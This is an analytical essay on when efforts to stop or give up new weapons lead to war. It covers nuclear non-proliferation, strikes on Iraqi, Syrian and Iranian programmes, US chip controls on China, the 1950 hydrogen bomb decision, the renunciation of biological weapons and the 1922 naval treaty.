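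Trying to build nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, because a state may provoke an attack long before it has a weapon to deter one. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, before either country had a bomb. A state that already has working weapons therefore faces quite a different choice from one that would need several years to build them.

These are also only the best-known cases, and people remember them because something notable happened. Dozens of other countries could build a bomb but haven't, and most have never faced an invasion. Counting them all would make restraint look very safe, partly because many have no dangerous neighbour. We can't calculate a reliable percentage for the risk from this record, but it does suggest that the danger depends mainly on a state's enemies and allies.

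### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection have revived interest in the bomb among US allies. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should consider the most modern weapons available, including nuclear ones. Around 70 per cent or more of South Koreans regularly tell pollsters that they want their country to have its own bomb. Supporters argue that North Korea's missiles can now reach American cities, so a future American president might hesitate to defend South Korea. President Lee Jae-myung said in August 2025 that the country would keep to the NPT. South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear power and imports the fuel, which suppliers could cut off if it left the treaty.

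European governments have mostly asked for a share in another country's nuclear deterrent. Under NATO's existing arrangement, the United States stores nuclear bombs in several European countries, whose aircraft could carry them in a war if the American president agreed. Several European states, including Germany, said in 2025 that they wanted similar arrangements with France and Britain, according to SIPRI. In March 2026 President Macron said that France was discussing this with Germany and Britain, and that he had ordered an increase in French warheads. Sweden and Finland were once known for supporting disarmament from outside any alliance. Tytti Erasto, a SIPRI researcher, told DW (2026) that their nuclear policy had shifted drastically since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and their entry into NATO.

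Sharing of this kind doesn't add a new nuclear state, because the owner still decides whether to use the weapons. It also requires the allies to trust Paris as they have trusted Washington, which they have begun to doubt. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned that relying more on nuclear weapons could significantly increase nuclear risks.

Officially, these governments still support the treaty. In March 2026 Germany, Japan, Poland, Türkiye and eight other countries submitted joint proposals for the NPT's five-yearly review (Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties*, 2026). The conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May and failed to agree on a final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted that the text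 criticise Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

It was the third failure in a row. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that this time agreement seemed possible until the end. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments still praise the treaty but do too little to carry it out. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm looks especially weak, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range arsenals expired in February 2026.

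Members' failure to agree on a document is a poor guide to whether the treaty will survive. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement, and analysts have been predicting the treaty's collapse since the 1970s. The members plan to meet again in 2031, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. If a country such as South Korea decided to leave and build a bomb, that would matter far more than another failed conference, since other members hold back partly because they expect their neighbours to do the same.

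## When does stopping others from getting a weapon lead to war?

Most states without nuclear weapons choose not to build them, but other states have pressured some of them to hold back, in a few cases with air strikes. A war that starts this way is over enforcement, and the states doing the enforcing can keep their own weapons. The United States and Israel, which bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, both have nuclear weapons.

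An agreement not to get a weapon can lead to the same kind of war if someone has to enforce it. Iran promised to go without nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the two countries that bombed Iran said they were keeping it from building them.

### From export controls to invasion

The mildest form of denial is refusing to sell the technology. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear equipment began coordinating their export rules. Sanctions go further by cutting off trade, loans or aid that may have nothing to do with weapons, as a punishment. Sabotage destroys equipment without an open attack. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed. Air strikes are more severe than sabotage, and invasion is the most severe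 form of denial.

Harsher measures usually do more damage to a programme, but they also give the target more reason to fight back. A government can answer export controls with trade measures of its own and can pretend that sabotage was an accident. After an air strike, it has to choose, often in public, between retaliating and looking weak.

Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions work mainly as a threat. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against nuclear programmes much more likely. He finds that since then the prospect of sanctions has kept other states from starting programmes. Sanctions have not halted programmes already under way, which is why they have a poor reputation. States that depend on American trade or protection have the most to lose, so only isolated governments go ahead.

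This selection effect can hide many successes. Suppose 20 governments are tempted to start a weapons programme, and 17 decide against it because they fear sanctions. The other three start one and continue despite being sanctioned. Anyone who studied only those three would conclude that sanctions always fail, even though the threat of sanctions deterred 85 per cent of the governments.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. Sanctions may not fully explain the decline, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained most of its members over the same period and the Cold War ended. Miller's strongest examples are South Korea and Taiwan, which gave in to American pressure after starting programmes.

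A threat of sanctions works only if the target expects to escape them by complying, because a government that expects punishment either way has little reason to stop. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that the United States had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their programmes. The state trying to block the weapon therefore has a commitment problem too, since it must convince the target that it will not punish compliance.

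### Who attacks whom

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in states that did not yet have the bomb. His survey ends before the recent strikes on Iran. Most of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Between 1942 and 1944 the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which they thought the German bomb programme needed. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991.

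Fuhrmann also describes about a dozen attacks that governments considered and dropped. President Kennedy looked at options against China that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant and got no encouragement. In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks that raid could well have started a war.

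In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps statistically analyzed attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans for such attacks, from 1941 to 2000. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two governments' foreign policies conflicted. FORRT's entry on this study in its register of repeated studies records that other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same figure for the effect of past fighting. This confirms that calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

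Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation does not deter attackers. Some of Fuhrmann's own examples are evidence against this. The United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and India worried about condemnation. These fears may be decisive in particular cases even if they have no clear effect on average.

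### Why attackers wait

Enmity helps explain which states attack, but not when they do it. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that watches a rival's weapons programme with imperfect intelligence. The programme has an early stage and a late one, and in any year of either stage it may make no progress. Attacking during the early stage may start a war over a programme that would never have produced a weapon, so the watching state prefers to wait until its rival seems close to getting one.

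The longer a state goes without news of a rival's bomb, the more it suspects that the rival is close to building one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early-stage programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of reaching the late stage, and that a late-stage programme has a 10 per cent chance each year of producing a bomb, starting in the year it gets there. After one year, the chances are 80 per cent that the programme is still in its early stage, 18 per cent that it is in the late stage without a bomb, and 2 per cent that it has produced one. Bas and Coe assume that everyone would know about a finished bomb, so if nobody has seen one, the chance that the programme is in the late stage is 18 / (80 + 18), or about 18 per cent. Repeating the calculation for later years gives the following results.

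| Years without news | Still in early stage | In late stage, no bomb | Chance of late stage if no bomb has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% | 43% |
| 4 | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| 10 | 11% | 43% | 80% |

A state that attacked once this chance passed 50 per cent would attack after four years. There would still be a 48 per cent chance that the programme was in its early stage, which would make the attack what Bas and Coe call a mistaken war. Reliable news that the programme is still in its early stage brings the suspicion back to zero.

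In the model, milder forms of denial can also backfire. Sabotage that sets a programme back slightly makes a bomb less likely. But after a large setback, the watching state usually becomes willing to wait much longer, which gives the programme more chances to succeed. Bas and Coe find in simulations that the longer wait generally outweighs the setback, so war becomes less likely and a bomb more likely. Better intelligence usually makes mistaken wars rarer, but it can make war more common overall because the watching state more often catches a programme in its late stage. These results apply when the two sides can't reach a deal.

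Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a weapons programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or nearly finished. A government must be offered more in a late deal, so if it expects one, it has a reason to turn down an early deal and keep building.

They tested the 2016 model on 22 episodes, counting a programme as near success if American intelligence thought it might produce a bomb within four years. They report that a programme's progress, and what intelligence agencies believed about it, explain most of the outcomes. But they classify the Iraqi programme that Israel bombed in 1981 and the Syrian one it bombed in 2007 as far from success, so Israel's two best-known strikes don't seem to fit the model. Israel may have wanted to strike before the reactors started up, because bombing a reactor after that can spread radioactive material. That deadline may come years before a bomb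 is close.

A rival's progress toward a weapon matters less if the weapon would not change the balance of power much. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, find that war is more likely when the expected power shift is large, probable and lasting, which agrees with the preventive-war condition in the bargaining model. In one of their examples, President Truman wrote a private note in June 1946 about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin. He did not do so, which they attribute partly to the American belief that the Soviet bomb was many years away. Their other examples include the Musket Wars in nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Maori tribes with guns attacked tribes without them. Bas and Coe think they did so partly to strike before their rivals could get guns too.

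### Osirak, 1981

France supplied Iraq with the Osirak research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the IAEA inspected it. Iranian aircraft bombed it in September 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them against Israel.

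Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor did not lead to war, partly because Iraq was already fighting Iran. Scholars disagree about whether the strike stopped Iraq from building a bomb. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann cite two of the best-known doubters, Dan Reiter and Richard Betts ("The Osirak Fallacy"). The doubters argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs and that French technicians and inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt.

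In 2011 Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued, from Iraqi sources, that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, which was slower but much easier to hide. Defenders of the attack reply that the delay was a success, because Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Both arguments can be right. Israel's strike closed one route to the bomb and made Saddam more determined to find another. By 1991 Iraq may have been less than a year from a test, and Bas and Coe assume that Iraq would have succeeded without the Gulf War. If so, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by about a decade at most, and the war then stopped Iraq from getting one.

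### Iraq, 2003

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted the programme and could probably build a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or much sooner if it obtained fissile material abroad.

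Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. The American team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The invasion and the fighting that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

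Years without inspectors had made the American government more suspicious, as the model would predict. In the model, good news from inspectors also calms the watching state, but in 2003 it did not, because American officials distrusted the inspectors and thought Saddam was good at hiding things. Many also wanted to remove him for other reasons, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Iraq war shows that a government can fight a preventive war over a weapon that does not exist, but fear of weapons may not have been its only cause.

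### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush refused because he thought an attack without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel then destroyed the reactor that September.

Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the site and denied ever having had a reactor there, while Israel did not officially comment for more than ten years. Israel's silence made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate, because he could avoid admitting what he had lost. Fuhrmann points out that the attacker also had an advantage because Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each relied on a single crucial site, whereas Iran had at least half a dozen.

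### Iran since 2025

In 2015 Iran accepted a deal that limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs, though Iran has always denied wanting one.

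Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The fighting lasted twelve days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. The inspectors had never visited another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had only just declared.

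War resumed on 28 February 2026. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials, so the attackers were targeting the government as well as its nuclear sites. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but the agreement soon collapsed in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). About a fifth of the world's oil used to pass through the strait.

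Fighting continued at a lower level into the winter. In November Bahrain and Kuwait were intercepting drones and other aerial attacks, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). In early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports and Iran was claiming that tankers had hit its mines. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported President Trump saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* puts the death toll at 8,000 or more but gives no source for the figure.

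The attacks have also left the IAEA knowing much less than before. Since June 2025 inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in September 2026. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. In November the IAEA reported that it could not confirm what had happened to the enriched uranium and did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Iran replied that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

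Supporters of the war argue that Iran might have had a bomb by now without it. JNS reported that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said in November that victory meant Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, and that economic pressure had removed the need for more military action. Rubio may be right about the bomb, but the strikes of June 2025 did not settle the matter, and they ended the inspections that might have reassured Iran's enemies. Iran won't readmit inspectors while it expects to be bombed, and its enemies keep threatening to bomb it partly because they can't see what it is doing.

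### How often denial leads to war

The famous strikes are a small part of the record. Bleek lists 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. The table sorts the main cases in which others tried to stop a programme or seriously considered using force to do so.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| War in which the programme was a main reason | Iraq 2003; Iran 2025–26 |
| Strike without a wider war | Iraq 1981; Syria 2007 |
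| Attacks during a war with other causes | Germany 1942–44; Iraq 1980 and 1991; Iran 1984–88; Israel 1991 |
| Attack considered, then dropped | China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
| Programme ended under pressure, without an attack on it | South Korea, Taiwan, Libya |

The table names 13 countries, which leaves about 18 others on Bleek's list, including Sweden, Argentina and Brazil. On this count, outsiders went to war mainly over a nuclear programme in two of the 31 countries, or about 6 per cent. Bas and Coe would add a third because they think Egyptian fears about Israel's programme helped cause the Six-Day War of 1967, though they acknowledge that historians dispute this.

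The risk varies too much between countries for that average to be a good guide to any particular case. An attack on Sweden was unlikely. The danger has been much greater for autocracies with a history of war against a stronger neighbour or a superpower, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, which were all attacked.

Attackers struck countries that could not do them much harm in return and generally left stronger ones alone, so the low number of wars partly reflects their caution. That number doesn't show that a strike on China in 1964 or North Korea in 1994 would have ended as quietly as the raid on Osirak.

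### American chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, along with the machines and software for making advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The US government said it wanted to keep China from using them to develop weapons and other military systems. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking machines. President Trump later relaxed part of the policy, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The argument in Washington continued into late 2026, when Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about AI chips and China.

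China has responded with economic measures rather than force. It complained to the World Trade Organization, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron, and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. It has also invested tens of billions of dollars in its own chip industry and discouraged companies from relying on Nvidia.

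Some people nevertheless fear that the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. China claims the island, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. A war would probably wreck TSMC's factories. Losing them would once have hurt both China and the United States, but China has less to lose now that it is cut off from the best chips. In the bargaining model, China's smaller loss narrows the range of peaceful settlements but still leaves room for a deal.

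The danger would be greater if Chinese leaders came to believe the controls would leave their country permanently weaker. China would then have a motive for preventive war, and destroying TSMC would deprive the United States of its main source of AI chips. People who make this argument often cite Japan in 1941. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil and cut off those shipments that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's navy expected to run short of oil within about two years. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

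Cutting off China's advanced chips is only partly comparable to cutting off Japan's oil in 1941. Japan's fleet could not have sailed without oil, while China can still buy ordinary chips, make many of its own and design around the shortage. Japan could hope to capture oilfields and use them, but an invader who captured TSMC's factories in Taiwan intact would still need foreign machines, spare parts and engineers to run them. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than the island's chip industry. An invasion would risk war with the United States and the loss of much of China's trade.

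Defenders of the controls add that the controls may make war less likely by slowing the growth of Chinese military power. If a weaker China is less confident of taking Taiwan, it has more reason to wait. But waiting makes sense only if Chinese leaders expect their position to improve. If they expect the gap to keep growing, they have a reason to act sooner.

China has responded to the chip controls with four years of trade retaliation, which suggests that the controls have not pushed it close to war. This is weak evidence about what China would do if it thought it was losing its chance to get a decisive technology, because a government that still expects to catch up has no reason to fight over chips.

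## What happened when great powers considered holding back a new weapon?

Great powers have sometimes considered giving up a new weapon, as well as denying it to others. In 1922 the United States agreed with its naval rivals to stop building battleships. It decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969.

### The hydrogen bomb debate, 1949–50

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made America's nuclear weapons, urged his colleagues to respond with a "Super", a weapon in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion larger, limited only by what a ship or aircraft could carry.

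The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) expected the Super to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort. In the same report, they called for more fissile material and for atomic bombs that armies could use on the battlefield, so they weren't against nuclear weapons in general.

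The advisers disagreed about how to hold back. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought its only purpose was to devastate a vast area, which might make it "a weapon of genocide". They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. They also hoped the American example would help limit war.

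The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil "in any light." The majority proposed that the United States hold back on its own, but Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test from outside the Soviet Union, so the pledge would not need inspectors.

The five commissioners split three to two against building the Super. Their chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman a joint memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), in which they all accepted that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans. They also agreed that by 1956 the Super might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than more fission bombs would. Even the two who favoured the weapon, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about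 international controls first.

### The case for building it

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), who led the armed forces, wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They thought American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it, and that having the bomb might deter war. Senator McMahon wrote Truman a 5,000-word letter saying that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got it first. Dean worried that a Soviet monopoly would shake Western Europe's confidence in the United States.

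Strauss also thought announcing restraint was dangerous. He didn't think the Kremlin would believe the announcement, and if the United States changed its mind during a crisis, the reversal might look like preparation for war. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the commission, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Both men could have been right, since the laboratories might have been able to reverse course easily even at a bad time for diplomacy.

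The physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb for years, publicly answered the moral objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 1950. He wrote that a scientist's job was to find out how the laws of nature work, and that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build the bomb.

By then Truman had decided. On 31 January 1950 he met the three men he had asked for advice: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the meeting lasted seven minutes. In his account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that left him no choice.

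In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public only that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, he told the commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman asked what the Soviets could do, but he did not ask how much danger the United States would be in if they did it first.

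### What waiting would have risked

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later tried to answer that question by comparing the two countries' tests in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand times that.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Approximate force |
|---|---|---|---|
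| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that got part of its force from fusion | 400 kilotons |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a design that aircraft could carry | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

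Strauss later claimed that Truman had acted just in time, because the first Soviet fusion test came less than a year after the American one. York replied that the 1953 Soviet bomb was no more powerful than King, and that its design could not be scaled up indefinitely as Mike's could.

York then imagined that the United States had held back while the Soviets went ahead. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Their test of August 1953 would have alarmed the Americans into starting their own programme. The Americans had taken 33 months to go from Truman's decision to the Mike test, and better computers and more advanced theory would have helped them in this scenario. York therefore expected an American test between September 1955 and April 1956, from about two months before the Soviet test to five months after it.

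A lead of five months would have made little difference, because building a large arsenal usually takes years after a first test. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200. In the bargaining model, the shift in power would have been too small to give either side much reason for war.

York thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958. In reality, Mike had shown them that much larger bombs were possible, and its fallout may have given them clues about the design.

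Soviet records and memoirs that appeared later support only part of this argument. Soviet physicists had been studying fusion weapons seriously since 1948, so their programme did not begin as a response to Truman. But less than four weeks after his announcement, the government ordered them to build the bomb they tested in 1953, and the announcement may have hurried that decision. Scientists from the programme later said they had not been equipped to learn Mike's design from its fallout. They worked out a comparable design for themselves in the spring of 1954.

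Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead either way. If so, the advisers who hoped to influence Moscow by example were wrong. But York's worst case assumes the Soviets would ignore the example, so Sakharov's judgment doesn't refute it.

York's estimate of the American delay is easier to challenge. Mike worked because Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new design in early 1951, and nobody could have known in 1950 how long that would take. If the Americans had started in August 1953 and needed twice as long, the Soviets would have led by more than three years. They could have built a sizeable force in that time, though the United States would still have had thousands of fission bombs.

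Bundy found York's argument convincing technically but not politically. He thought a president who had held back would have suffered terrible political damage after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. Bundy thought Truman had decided correctly on the choice he was offered.

### The offer nobody made

Bundy complained that Truman was offered only two choices, to renounce the weapon unilaterally or to build it. He thought the United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, an idea close to Fermi and Rabi's. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure its bomb worked without testing it, and the Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. Both sides could have continued theoretical research, so a state that kept to the ban would not have fallen far behind one that broke it.

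Nobody presented this idea to Truman. Secrecy limited the debate to very few people, and even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, didn't know how many atomic bombs the country had. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, privately urged Acheson to seek an agreement before the first test, but by then the programme had too much momentum.

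A test ban would have needed a careful definition. The Americans used a little fusion fuel to boost a fission bomb in 1951, and King was larger than the partly thermonuclear bomb the Soviets tested in 1953, so negotiators could not have relied on size alone. But the Americans knew immediately that the 1953 explosion had involved fusion, which suggests they could have caught a violation. It is much less clear that Stalin would have agreed to a ban. Bundy claims only that nobody explored the possibility.

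### Giving up biological weapons

The United States began a biological weapons programme during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it had stocks of anthrax and other agents, a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a factory in Arkansas. The public knew little about the programme but was angry about chemical weapons. The army was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas testing ground in Utah.

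After a review he ordered in May 1969, President Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep the option of using the weapons.

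Nixon had several reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind and weather can carry them to the wrong place, so they were of little use on a battlefield. The United States could already threaten any attacker with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also relatively cheap, so American research might have shown poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction without building a nuclear bomb. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, pressed this last point. The decision also gave Nixon a popular peace measure when he was under heavy criticism over Vietnam.

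His decision made a treaty easier to reach. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which more governments wanted to keep. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose.

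The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been hard anyway, because a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory and a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample. Governments negotiated over an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought the system would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

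### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Soviet leaders approved a large new programme in the early 1970s and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make some bacteria resistant to antibiotics. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, an essay by AI Impacts, gives Soviet biological weapons as its best example of a government secretly doing something that most people considered unethical.

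Former members of the programme said that many of them believed the Americans were cheating too. Like Sakharov's judgment of Stalin, this suggests that Soviet officials were likely to see one-sided American restraint as a trick. There was an American breach, though it was tiny compared with the Soviet one. In 1975 the CIA admitted that it had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin that Nixon's order required it to destroy.

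On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted south on the wind. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant and publicly asked for an explanation in March 1980. Meselson at first found the meat story plausible. In 1992 he led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. That year President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

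### What the Soviet cheating gained

The Soviet Union acquired biological weapons that might have killed enormous numbers of people in a war. But the government denied having them, so it couldn't openly use them to deter or threaten anyone. Even hinting at a threat would have meant admitting that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme also made a surprise biological attack possible, but the Soviet Union would have had to expect a nuclear response.

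The cheating did not visibly make war more likely. The accusation over Sverdlovsk worsened relations with the United States, but they were already very bad because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan three months earlier. The clearest evidence of the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private rather than exposing the programme publicly, partly because they wanted his cooperation on other matters. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

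The cheating still did harm. It killed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk, trained thousands of specialists whom other governments might have tried to hire, and gave critics of arms control a powerful example. It might also have been disastrous if war had broken out for some other reason, and the absence of war is weak evidence of how dangerous the weapons were.

Keeping an American biological arsenal would not obviously have helped. A country defends itself against disease with vaccines, drugs and early warning, not with its own germs. An arsenal might have added to deterrence, but the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Like the advisers in 1949, Nixon proposed giving up one terrible weapon while keeping another, so we can't judge from either example how safe a state would be if it gave up its only strong deterrent.

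### The battleship treaty of 1922

Strauss told Truman in 1949 that the United States had a historic policy of being at least as well armed as any other country. His example was the naval ratio, which came from a treaty in which the United States had agreed to limit its own fleet.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning powerful new battleships, which most admirals thought would decide any future war at sea. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised delegates at a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, most of which he named. Many were old, and others were still under construction.

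The five-power treaty that followed in February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battlecruisers.

| Country | Capital ships allowed, in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty also stopped most new battleship construction for ten years and limited each ship to 35,000 tons. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60, but Hughes knew it would accept less because American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams. In return for Japan accepting 60 per cent, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to fight Japan near the Japanese coast.

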